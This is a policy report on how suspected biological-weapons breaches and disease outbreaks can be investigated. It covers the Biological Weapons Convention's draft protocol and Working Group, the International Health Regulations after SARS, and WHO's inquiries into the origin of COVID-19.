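The United States had paid for years to improve Ukrainian public health and veterinary laboratories, through a Defense Department programme that grew out of efforts to secure former Soviet weapons material. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said that documents it had obtained there showed a military biological programme. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories monitored disease. In March the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Jakob and colleagues describe Russia's claims as a disinformation campaign unsupported by credible evidence.

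At Russia's request, a consultative meeting under Article V opened in Geneva on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length. Russia said the answers were inadequate, many other delegations said they were sufficient, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion.

In October Russia made the first complaint in the Convention's history under Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, to report by 30 November. The Council voted on 2 November 2022:

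| Vote | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | 2 | China, Russia |
| Against | 3 | Britain, France, United States |
| Abstained | 10 | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

China argued that Russia's concerns deserved an answer and that an investigation could provide one. The three opponents called the allegations baseless, and several of the states that abstained said they had seen no convincing evidence of a breach. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

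The Council was probably right about the evidence. Its procedure is harder to defend, because members had to judge whether the accusation was credible before anyone had investigated it, and both the accuser and the accused had a vote. The proposed commission would have had the same flaw, because it would have consisted of the same fifteen governments. A well-founded complaint against a permanent member would face the same procedure, and the accused could veto it even if it received nine votes.

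### VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group

The idea of giving the Convention its own inspectors dates from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint only. VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. The off-site measures included satellite imagery and the monitoring of scientific publications. The on-site measures included interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations and instruments left running in a factory.

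The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some combinations would be useful. For example, inspectors could compare a declaration with the equipment they found and with what the staff told them. In September 1994 a special conference of the parties considered the VEREX report and set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument, which became known as the protocol.

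The Ad Hoc Group began substantive work in 1995, and progress was slow. A draft from March 1997 would have required each state to declare its relevant facilities within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Square brackets, which mark disputed text, enclosed the number 60, the word "verification" and the reference to the future organisation that would receive the declarations. At a later session, the group spent 12 of its 29 meetings on measures to promote compliance and four on an annex about investigations.

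By 2001 the Group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, thought negotiators would never resolve the disputed, bracketed passages one by one. That March he circulated a complete text of about 200 pages that replaced them with his own compromises.

### The two kinds of investigation in the draft protocol

Tóth's text would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors and an Executive Council of elected member states. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain other sites. Inspectors would have made short visits to some of these sites, chosen at random rather than on suspicion. The text also provided for two kinds of investigation into suspected breaches.

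In a *field investigation*, inspectors would have visited a place where people, animals or plants had been exposed to an agent in a way that raised concern about a breach, including through an alleged attack. They would have examined patients, taken samples and traced the course of the outbreak. In a *facility investigation*, they would have entered a laboratory or factory that a state suspected of prohibited work.

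The text made facility investigations harder to start than field investigations. In general, a field investigation would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it, whereas a facility investigation would need a majority of the votes in favour. The rules differed because a state that has suffered an outbreak will often want a field team, but a facility team enters a company or military laboratory that has secrets to protect, and the request might be malicious.

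Both kinds of investigation had strict timetables. The Executive Council had to decide quickly, and inspectors would then have had a few days in a facility or some weeks in the field. Under the principle of managed access, the host could cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms. In return, it had to make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way, such as by letting them see part of a document or interview the person in charge.

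Under the draft protocol, a natural outbreak did not in itself count as a compliance concern, so a state asking for a field investigation had to explain why it thought the disease was not natural. The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which came from a secret weapons plant, could have met that test. The protocol would not have covered a leak from a laboratory doing lawful research, because such a leak would not have breached the convention. So even if the negotiations had succeeded in 2001, there would have been a gap in the arrangements for investigating an event like COVID-19, although the organisation would have had trained inspectors and declarations from some of the relevant laboratories.

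### The American objections of 2001 and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States expected to host many of the visits because it had a large biodefence programme and the world's leading biotechnology industry. It also worried that the protocol's trade provisions would weaken export controls.

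Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and give governments a way to pursue their suspicions, and had never promised certainty. On business secrets, they pointed to the managed access rules and to European countries with large pharmaceutical industries that were ready to accept the text. They also complained that the US government was rejecting the text partly for being weak, when American negotiators had pressed for several of the limits on visits and investigations that weakened it.

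Iraq offered evidence for both sides of the debate. UN inspectors went there in 1991 with far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and Iraq still concealed its offensive biological programme for four years. However, the inspectors made the concealment untenable by tracing imports of bacterial growth medium, tonnes of which Iraq could not account for.

The objection about verification is strongest for facility investigations. A government with a few days' warning could clean a fermenter, and the equipment in a vaccine plant looks much the same whatever its purpose. The objection is weaker for field investigations, where investigators have patients to examine and an outbreak to reconstruct. A narrower agreement on field investigations alone might have addressed some American concerns, but the Ad Hoc Group had negotiated a single package, so the provisions for field investigations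 failed with the rest.

The talks stopped in August 2001. At the Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other parties were so angry that they suspended the conference for a year. The parties never ended the mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) specifies that its proposals do not replace the mandate, so in principle the parties could still reconvene the Ad Hoc Group.

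### The Working Group of 2023–26

For the next two decades the parties mostly discussed measures that each country could take at home. In 2021 the US official Bonnie Jenkins proposed a new working group to look at further measures, including some that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events, a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie, noted at the time. The Review Conference of 2022 agreed to set one up. The Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention covers seven areas:

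- international cooperation and assistance;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness;
- organisation, institutions and finance.

The breadth helps explain why governments accepted the group. Many developing countries care most about access to biotechnology, which Article X of the Convention promises them, and several Western governments care more about compliance. Each side can withhold agreement on the other's priority until it gets its own. The parties have therefore tied negotiations on two new bodies, one for cooperation and one for scientific advice, so closely that delegates reorder paragraphs to make the two texts match.

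On compliance, the BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 recommends a second working group but would not create any inspectors. The new group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year to develop measures that might be legally binding. It would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site verification, a possible permanent organisation and a pool of trained experts from all regions. It would also study "potential investigative measures" for examining alleged breaches quickly and credibly, balanced against the need to protect security and commercial secrets. Much of this agenda was already under discussion in the 1990s.

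Even this modest recommendation has taken longer than planned. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explained that the December 2025 session could not finish the report. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported only modest progress after another week of talks in February 2026.

At the start of the Working Group's August 2026 session, the Chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, expected delegations to formally accept text they had already accepted informally, and to do so quickly, but a delegation objected to the first such paragraph. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes his visible frustration as more objections followed. He then sent delegates into small groups to work on the hardest topics.

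The group on verification, led by the Netherlands, produced the most relevant result for investigations. Delegations had disagreed about what the proposed second working group should discuss. The Dutch facilitator used the structure of the Convention's Article I to order the discussion, starting with prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the Chair asked whether everyone could accept the text and heard no objection. Almost all of the passages on the second group's agenda are now green.

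By the end of the week, 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure measures the amount of text, so it is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to settle. The unsettled parts include trade sanctions and export restrictions, which the parties have argued about for decades, and the use of consensus in any new bodies. Green text is provisional, since a state can withdraw its agreement if the parties do not adopt the whole report.

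As of early October, the final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Those are the last five days of negotiation before the Review Conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, questions whether negotiators made enough progress in August to finish on schedule. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

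### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised the diplomats who follow the Convention, because the United States had resisted verification talks since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reported that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged other governments to treat the speech as a political opening rather than dwell on its technical merits. By early December he could find no further action from Washington.

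The follow-up came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event alongside the annual meeting of the parties in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, said AI could help governments with their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early, screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve investigations, including attribution. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, noted that the United States had submitted no working paper and that the speakers avoided questions about how such a system would work.

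Little seems to have changed since. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran on attacks against medical and biological facilities. That week the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the verification text, which suggests that it has not settled on any binding system.

AI could plausibly help to search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. A warning from such a system would only justify a closer look, and investigators would still need permission to enter the suspected facility. CBW Events (2025) asked whether governments would accept a system's output if nobody could see how the system reached it. A government facing an accusation would have a strong incentive to reject the output, particularly if an American company had built the model.

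### Whether consensus could produce a power to investigate

The Working Group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block any sentence. In August the Chair asked Iran whether it accepted a paragraph proposing regular discussions about cooperation, a subject Iran champions. Iran said no because it still had questions about the wider text, and the meeting moved on. A paragraph giving foreign inspectors the right to enter a laboratory would face more resistance.

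States negotiating by consensus can agree to intrusive inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came out of a consensus-based negotiating body in 1992, allows them at short notice. When it was negotiated, Russia was cooperative, the US government wanted the treaty, and the chemical industry had helped to design the rules. The technical problem was also easier, because a militarily useful chemical arsenal involves large quantities of material. Fluegel reports that some BWC experts increasingly believe true verification of biology may be impossible, because legitimate and prohibited work use the same equipment and processes.

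A government that agrees to an investigative power accepts that it may be outvoted on an inspection of its own laboratories. The 2001 draft needed every state's agreement to be adopted, but would then have let a majority send inspectors. If investigations required consensus instead, the accused state could block each one, and the new procedure would add little to Article V. The role of consensus in new bodies is already disputed in the present draft, and any investigative power would provoke a similar argument.

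The main governments' positions leave some room for talks. China called in November 2025 for a binding protocol with effective verification, and India wants any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. However, Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections in recent sessions, and their ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely on the BWC. The US position is unclear. Governments can also easily support verification in general while there is no text on who may enter which building. The parties can probably agree to discuss investigative measures, but they are unlikely to agree on the measures themselves in the near future.

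Governments that want to move faster could work outside the consensus forum. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. A protocol on biological investigations could follow the same route, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those most likely to face accusations could stay out. A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would be better, according to CBW Events, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It would suit investigations of alleged use and could strengthen the UNSGM, but it does not cover secret development or laboratory accidents.

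Timing is another obstacle. Under the October 2025 draft, the proposed second group would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. Enough governments would then have to ratify any protocol for it to take effect. If an outbreak in 2030 led one country to accuse another, the Convention would probably still offer only the consultation procedure that Cuba used in 1997 and the complaint procedure that Russia used in 2022.

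## What WHO may verify: the 2003 SARS outbreak and the International Health Regulations

Since 2007, governments have had a legal duty to reply when WHO asks about a suspicious outbreak, even if WHO's only source is a news story or an email. This duty resulted largely from the SARS epidemic of 2003, when WHO relied on unofficial reports and issued worldwide warnings without clear authority.

### SARS in China, November 2002 to April 2003

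Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a coronavirus disease that killed about one in ten of the people known to have caught it. The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, but WHO had no official report for nearly three months. According to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), some of the earliest hints came from a Canadian search program that scanned more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease. The program collected over 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 needed a closer look.

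On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong within a week. WHO asked the Chinese government about it, and the next day the health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths. On 14 February the ministry described the illness as consistent with atypical pneumonia. Further tests ruled out anthrax and pneumonic plague, two diseases that might have raised suspicions of an attack.

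The ministry replied quickly with a case count, but WHO had no way to check it. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where he infected at least 12 other guests and visitors. Some of them carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. A week later Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, raised the alarm about patients in a hospital there.

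WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. On 15 March, with more than 150 cases reported, it issued a rare emergency travel advisory. By then, hospitals in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto had supplied enough evidence for WHO to warn the world without further help from China.

Finding out what had happened in Guangdong was much harder. Five WHO experts travelled to China in late March. That week the government reported 792 cases and 31 deaths up to the end of February, according to CIDRAP's *Chinese pneumonia outbreak linked to SARS* (2003). The earlier figure of 305 covered cases only up to 9 February, so some of the increase may have been new cases.

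PBS (2003) reported that the experts had to wait until 2 April for permission to visit Guangdong. That day, WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Guangdong and Hong Kong. The threat to trade and tourism may have helped change the government's mind, although other countries were also pressing it. A four-person team led by John MacKenzie of Australia (WHO, 2003) reached the province on 3 April, seven weeks after the ministry's first report.

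The government had still not approved visits to Beijing's hospitals on 9 April. Around the same time, a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that one army hospital alone had about 60 SARS patients. On 20 April the government admitted to more than 300 cases in Beijing, up from the 37 it had previously acknowledged, and replaced the health minister and the city's mayor, according to a timeline on Historydraft. So the correction owed much to a whistleblower and foreign pressure, and WHO could not have forced it.

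Researchers from Guangdong's disease control centre, WHO's Beijing office and institutions in Wales and Australia later used the province's case records to study the origin of the disease. Their paper, *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (2004), examined 1,454 confirmed cases. The early cases had appeared independently in several municipalities, and nine of 23 early patients were food handlers who had probably had contact with animals. Both findings pointed towards a wild animal source. The study depended on local officials' willingness to share the records they held.

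### Acting without clear authority

By 2003, the 1969 International Health Regulations (IHR) covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under them to report SARS, according to *SARS and International Law*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law.

Governments did not always report even the listed diseases. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on communicable diseases during the SARS epidemic, told the ESWI pandemic preparedness summit in 2022 that some governments had kept quiet to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies.

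The old rules did not clearly allow WHO to issue global alerts either, and ASIL described WHO's authority to issue them during SARS as unclear. Most governments wanted the warnings and did not object. But Canada protested when WHO advised against travel to Toronto on 23 April, and WHO withdrew the advice a week later. Canada had reported its cases openly, so other governments could see that doing the same might hurt their economies.

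In May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, WHO's member states met in the World Health Assembly and asked the Director-General to alert countries to serious threats and to take unofficial reports into account. One draft of the resolution would also have let WHO carry out studies on the spot "after informing the government concerned". ASIL observed that this might have allowed WHO to enter a country without permission, and suggested that this could be why states removed the wording before the vote. Under the adopted resolution, WHO would work with the national authorities.

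### From an unofficial report to a warning

WHO's member states adopted new Regulations in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. The new rules cover any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, rather than a list of diseases. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The rules also gave a legal basis to work WHO was already doing. In 2004, for example, its Western Pacific office had begun employing an officer to scan the media for rumours every day, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region*.

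Under the IHR, a government verifies an outbreak by answering WHO's questions about it. The text enclosed with WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines verification as "the provision of information by a State Party to WHO" to confirm the status of an event on its territory. In arms control, verification usually means that outsiders check a government's claims.

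Ideally the government reports first. Under Article 6, a state assesses an event using a standard decision chart and notifies WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. It must then keep WHO promptly informed, providing laboratory results, case numbers and the source of the risk where possible. Article 7 applies these duties to any unexpected or unusual event that might become an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source". A government must therefore report such an event whether it suspects an infected animal, a laboratory leak or an attack.

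Article 9 covers reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as a journalist, a doctor or a foreign laboratory. WHO assesses the report and passes the information to that government. Before acting on the report, WHO must consult the government and try to obtain verification. It may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified", which could worry a hospital doctor whose superiors want the outbreak kept quiet. Other countries must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, if they find imported cases or contaminated goods.

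WHO then requests verification under Article 10. The government has 24 hours to send an initial reply or acknowledgement and to provide whatever public health information is available. Because it only has to provide available information, officials can meet the deadline by replying that they know very little. If the event might be an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it, and can offer to mobilise experts to support the national authorities on site.

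If the government refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the government's views into account. Under Article 11, WHO must generally keep a country's own notifications from other states until certain conditions are met, for example once it has confirmed international spread. It may publish this information only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

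WHO's strongest power is in Article 12, which lets the Director-General declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees, after consulting that country and hearing from a committee of experts. The declaration can draw international attention to an outbreak, but it does not give investigators access to hospitals.

### What the Regulations leave out

The IHR give WHO no right to enter a country, so it needs the host's consent, as a UNSGM team does. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that WHO's constitution likewise allows emergency aid only at a government's request or with its acceptance.

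The Regulations set no penalty for a late, incomplete or false reply. Governments in a dispute are supposed to negotiate, and arbitration is compulsory only between those that have agreed to it. WHO can respond to a refusal by informing other countries, which may restrict travel or trade. Those restrictions are damaging, but a government that reported honestly can face the same ones.

WHO also has no mandate under the IHR to establish an outbreak's origin for its own sake, and the Regulations' definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. Under Article 6, however, states are expected to report the source of the risk where possible, so WHO can reasonably ask which market sold infected animals, or whether a laboratory worker was among the first patients. It would have a much weaker basis for demanding years of laboratory notebooks after the outbreak had ended.

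If a notification involves the work of another international organisation, WHO must pass it on to that organisation. For example, WHO sends reports of radiological events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own inspectors. WHO has no equivalent agency to notify of a suspicious disease outbreak.

### January 2020

On 31 December 2019 WHO's China office found a notice about viral pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO's monitoring software also picked up a post about the cases on ProMED, an email service for outbreak reports. WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January 2020 and offered help the next day. China replied on 3 January that there were 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause.

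In 2020 China took about two days to reply to WHO's request for verification, longer than the 24 hours that Article 10 allows. In February 2003 its health ministry had replied within a day, although it had no legal duty to do so. The initial delay in 2020 was short, however, and WHO informed all member states on 5 January.

Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the COVID-19 virus by about 5 January 2020, but no full sequence was public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one through a foreign colleague. Officials said until 20 January that there was no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. WHO staff visited Wuhan briefly on 20 and 21 January, and a larger international mission came to China in mid-February. The Chinese government maintains that it shared information openly and promptly.

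Article 10 lets WHO inform other states only if a government does not accept its offer of help. China never plainly refused. It gave partial answers and allowed limited visits, and the Regulations did not say how long a government could leave an offer unanswered before that counted as a refusal. WHO could have pressed harder in public, but would have risked losing the cooperation it had. The delay also mattered for finding the origin, because investigators cannot later recover early samples that nobody kept.

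### Proposals for stronger powers

At the World Health Assembly's request, WHO's Director-General set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. In its May 2021 report, the Panel argued that WHO should be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak immediately, without a government's approval. It also argued that WHO should have the power to investigate such outbreaks in any country, with access to the relevant sites at short notice. Governments would have to provide samples, and international experts would hold standing visas so that they could travel at once.

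In January 2022 the United States proposed more modest changes to the IHR, which relied mostly on deadlines that would have made stalling visible. A government would have 48 hours to accept WHO's help. If it did not, WHO would have to share its information with other states immediately, where the risk justified this. A government would also have to make reasonable efforts to let experts visit relevant sites, subject to its national law, and explain any refusal.

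Other countries supported some of the US proposals. WHO's compilation of the proposed amendments (2023) lists India, the United States and New Zealand as backing a 48-hour limit for assessing an event under Article 6, and attributes a similar limit to Russia and Malaysia. The Assembly adopted its final package by consensus on 1 June 2024. The table compares the main proposals on investigation with the outcome.

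| Issue | Rules of 2005 | Proposal | Amendments of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to assess an event under Article 6 | No limit in the article | 48 hours | No change |
| Acting on unofficial reports | WHO must first consult the government | United States: remove this requirement | No change |
| A government does not accept help | WHO may inform other states | United States: WHO must do so after 48 hours | WHO "should" inform them; no deadline |
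| Visits by experts | Only with consent | Independent Panel: access at short notice. United States: reasonable efforts to allow visits, and reasons for a refusal | No change |
| Compliance | No enforcement body | United States: a compliance committee | A committee to support implementation, without power to punish |

The change from "may" to "should" in Article 10 is the most relevant one for a disputed event. WHO is now expected to speak, though not obliged to, and a Director-General would find silence harder to defend. Article 8 has the same small change, which affects outbreaks that nobody yet understands. A government that lacks the information to complete its assessment "should" now keep WHO advised, where the earlier wording was "may".

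Most of the 2024 amendments deal with other matters, including fairer access to medicines and a new, higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025. They apply to 182 of 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page.

The 2024 text would probably have made little difference in January 2020. China had not refused help, so it is unclear whether the new "should" would have applied. The US version would have given Chinese officials two days to accept WHO's offer, after which WHO would have shared what it knew with other governments. That might have exposed the delay sooner, although WHO knew little at the start of January.

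### The sovereignty objection

Many opponents of stronger powers for WHO fear that it could use them to override elected governments. Some of this fear concerns lockdowns and vaccination, and the IHR address that part fairly directly. They define WHO's emergency recommendations as "non-binding advice", and Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws.

A more serious objection to giving WHO an investigative power is that foreign experts would enter places that a government now controls. The worries about secrets and malicious requests that shaped the BWC's draft protocol apply here too, and the experts' findings could cost the country billions in lost trade. Smaller countries might also doubt that WHO would ever use the power against a large one.

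Supporters answer that an outbreak endangers people in other countries, who have no say in how the first country's government handles it. States also exercise their sovereignty when they accept inspections by treaty, as members of the OPCW have done. This is a good case for entry by agreement, but it does not apply to a government that declines to join.

Some governments might look less hard for outbreaks if reporting one could bring in foreign investigators as well as travel bans. After South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Stronger powers for WHO would therefore work better alongside some protection for countries that report early, such as financial help or limits on travel bans.

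The deadlines proposed in 2022 seem easier to defend than the Panel's right of access. A deadline for answering barely constrains a government that intends to answer anyway, and other countries can see that a government has missed a deadline without entering its territory. But negotiators dropped even this modest proposal.

In July 2025 the Trump administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations, citing threats to American sovereignty. The United States had itself proposed much stronger amendments in 2022.

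### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

WHO's members negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, alongside the amendments, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. They postponed its most contested part, an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

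The original deadline was May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They now hope to finish before the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

The main dispute is over what countries get in return for their samples. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that companies could then make vaccines from those sequences without owing them anything. In September, member states were also still negotiating what a government must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully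 with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

A working system could help an investigation, because investigators could use an early genetic sequence to identify the pathogen and its closest known relatives. But the system is meant to speed up vaccines and tests, and investigators of a disputed origin would also need animal samples, market records and laboratory files.

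The agreement gives WHO no new power to obtain those. Under Article 22, nothing in the text allows WHO to order changes to national law or require governments to take specific actions. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, reports that the article rules out WHO mandates on vaccination and lockdowns. The drafters included the article to reassure governments worried about their sovereignty, and it would be very hard to read a right to enter a laboratory into the same treaty.

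The United States will not be part of these arrangements for now. President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO when he returned to office in January 2025, and the US government says it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News. WHO lost a major funder and the government that had pushed hardest for deadlines in 2022. NDTV reported in October 2026 that WHO had cut its budget by more than 20 per cent and shed hundreds of jobs, partly because of the US withdrawal and partly because other countries had cut foreign aid.

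The withdrawal left China paying the most in membership fees, although most of WHO's money comes from voluntary contributions and China is far from the largest donor overall. China has also nominated Song Li to succeed Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus as Director-General in 2027, and at least six other countries have nominated candidates. The Director-General decides how firmly WHO presses a government for answers, so a Chinese Director-General would face particular scrutiny over any request to Beijing about the origin of COVID-19.

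## WHO's inquiries into the origin of COVID-19

WHO has organised two inquiries into where the COVID-19 virus came from. For the first, an international team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021 working with Chinese scientists. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) carried out the second between 2021 and 2025. It mostly reviewed published research and had no access to sites in Wuhan. Both groups thought an animal source was the best explanation, but neither could show how the virus reached people.

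### The mandate and the terms agreed with China

The IHR gave WHO no mandate for this work, so its member states had to provide one. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA73.1, which asked the Director-General to help identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus and its route into people, using field missions among other means. The request did not mention laboratories and assumed an animal source, since a zoonotic disease is one that people catch from animals.

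WHO then had to negotiate with China over what a team could do there. They agreed on terms of reference, dated 31 July, for an approach "not excluding any hypothesis" (WHO, 2020). However, the listed studies cover patients, animals, food and sewage. The terms mention laboratory workers only as one of several groups whose stored blood researchers might test for antibodies, and they do not provide for examining a laboratory's records.

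The terms of reference divided the work into two phases. In Phase 1, researchers would look for missed cases in Wuhan's hospital and death records, interview the earliest known patients, and trace the suppliers of the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, where many of those patients had worked or shopped. Phase 2 would consist of longer studies, in China or elsewhere, that built on the results. The terms also stated that an epidemic does not necessarily start where doctors first detect it. That is true, but it also suited the Chinese government, which was suggesting that the virus had come from abroad.

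The terms required WHO and China to agree on who joined the visiting team. WHO advertised for candidates in August 2020, chose ten experts from ten countries, and sent their names to Beijing on 30 September. China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. WHO's list of the expertise it needed covered epidemiology, data science, diagnostic testing, food safety and animal health, but not laboratory biosafety.

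Nebehay (2020), in *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins*, reported that the United States complained that the negotiations had lacked transparency and that the terms departed from the Assembly's mandate. The complaint about secrecy seems fair, but the visit would not have happened without terms that China accepted.

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 international ones, seven of whom worked for WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health. Peter Ben Embarek of WHO and the Chinese professor Liang Wannian led it. All members had an equal voice and the team reached its conclusions jointly, so in practice neither side could publish a finding that the other rejected.

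Chinese researchers did nearly all the original data collection and analysis, much of it before the visit. The international experts reviewed the results and asked for further analyses, some of which they received. The joint report (WHO, 2021), published in March, describes the methods and results as the Chinese researchers presented them.

The study in Wuhan ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international team spent the first two weeks in quarantine and could speak to their Chinese colleagues only by video. For the rest of the stay they were under health monitoring, so both sides had to agree on every visit and interview in advance. Between 29 January and 4 February they went to two hospitals, two markets, three disease control centres, a community centre and an exhibition about COVID-19. They also visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies coronaviruses from bats.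 The authorities had closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and it had been empty since then.

Chinese health authorities had identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. About a third of those with a known exposure history had a link to the Huanan market, and nearly half had no link to any market. To look for earlier cases, 233 health institutions searched 76,253 patient records from October and November and found 92 possible cases, but further tests and a clinical review ruled them all out. At the Huanan market, 73 of 923 samples from surfaces, drains and equipment contained the virus, but no animal sample did. The team could not tell whether the virus had first infected people at the market or had arrived there with someone who was already ill.

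The visitors asked for line-by-line data on the 174 patients, with an anonymous entry for each person giving details such as when symptoms began and possible exposures. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they received only a summary. Liang later said that Chinese law prevented the visitors from copying or photographing some data, but that they had seen it while both sides analysed it together.

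An epidemiologist who could analyse the individual entries in the database could check how Chinese officials had decided that a patient had no link to the market, or test whether the pattern changed under a broader definition of a case. Seeing the database during a meeting, or having a summary of it, did not let the visitors do this, so they had to trust the officials' decisions.

### The likelihood ratings

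At the end of the visit, the joint team rated four possible routes on a verbal scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". It considered infection through an intermediate animal likely to very likely, direct infection from the original animal host possible to likely, introduction on frozen food possible, and a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. The team reached these ratings by discussing the arguments for and against each route and did not calculate probabilities.

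The laboratory rating was more confident than the evidence justified. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had assured the visiting team that they followed proper safety procedures, but the team did not physically inspect the institute. The higher rating for frozen food also looks odd, because nobody had tested the frozen products in the Huanan market at the start of the outbreak.

Ben Embarek told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had not wanted the report to discuss a laboratory at all. He said they agreed to include the laboratory hypothesis on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. By his account, the wording was at least partly negotiated.

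The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, questioned the laboratory rating as soon as the report appeared. "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," he wrote in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *WHO Report on COVID Pandemic Origins Zeroes In on Animal Markets*. He also said the team had told him it had difficulty getting raw data. In a statement the same day, the United States and 13 other governments criticised the study's delays and its lack of access to original data and samples.

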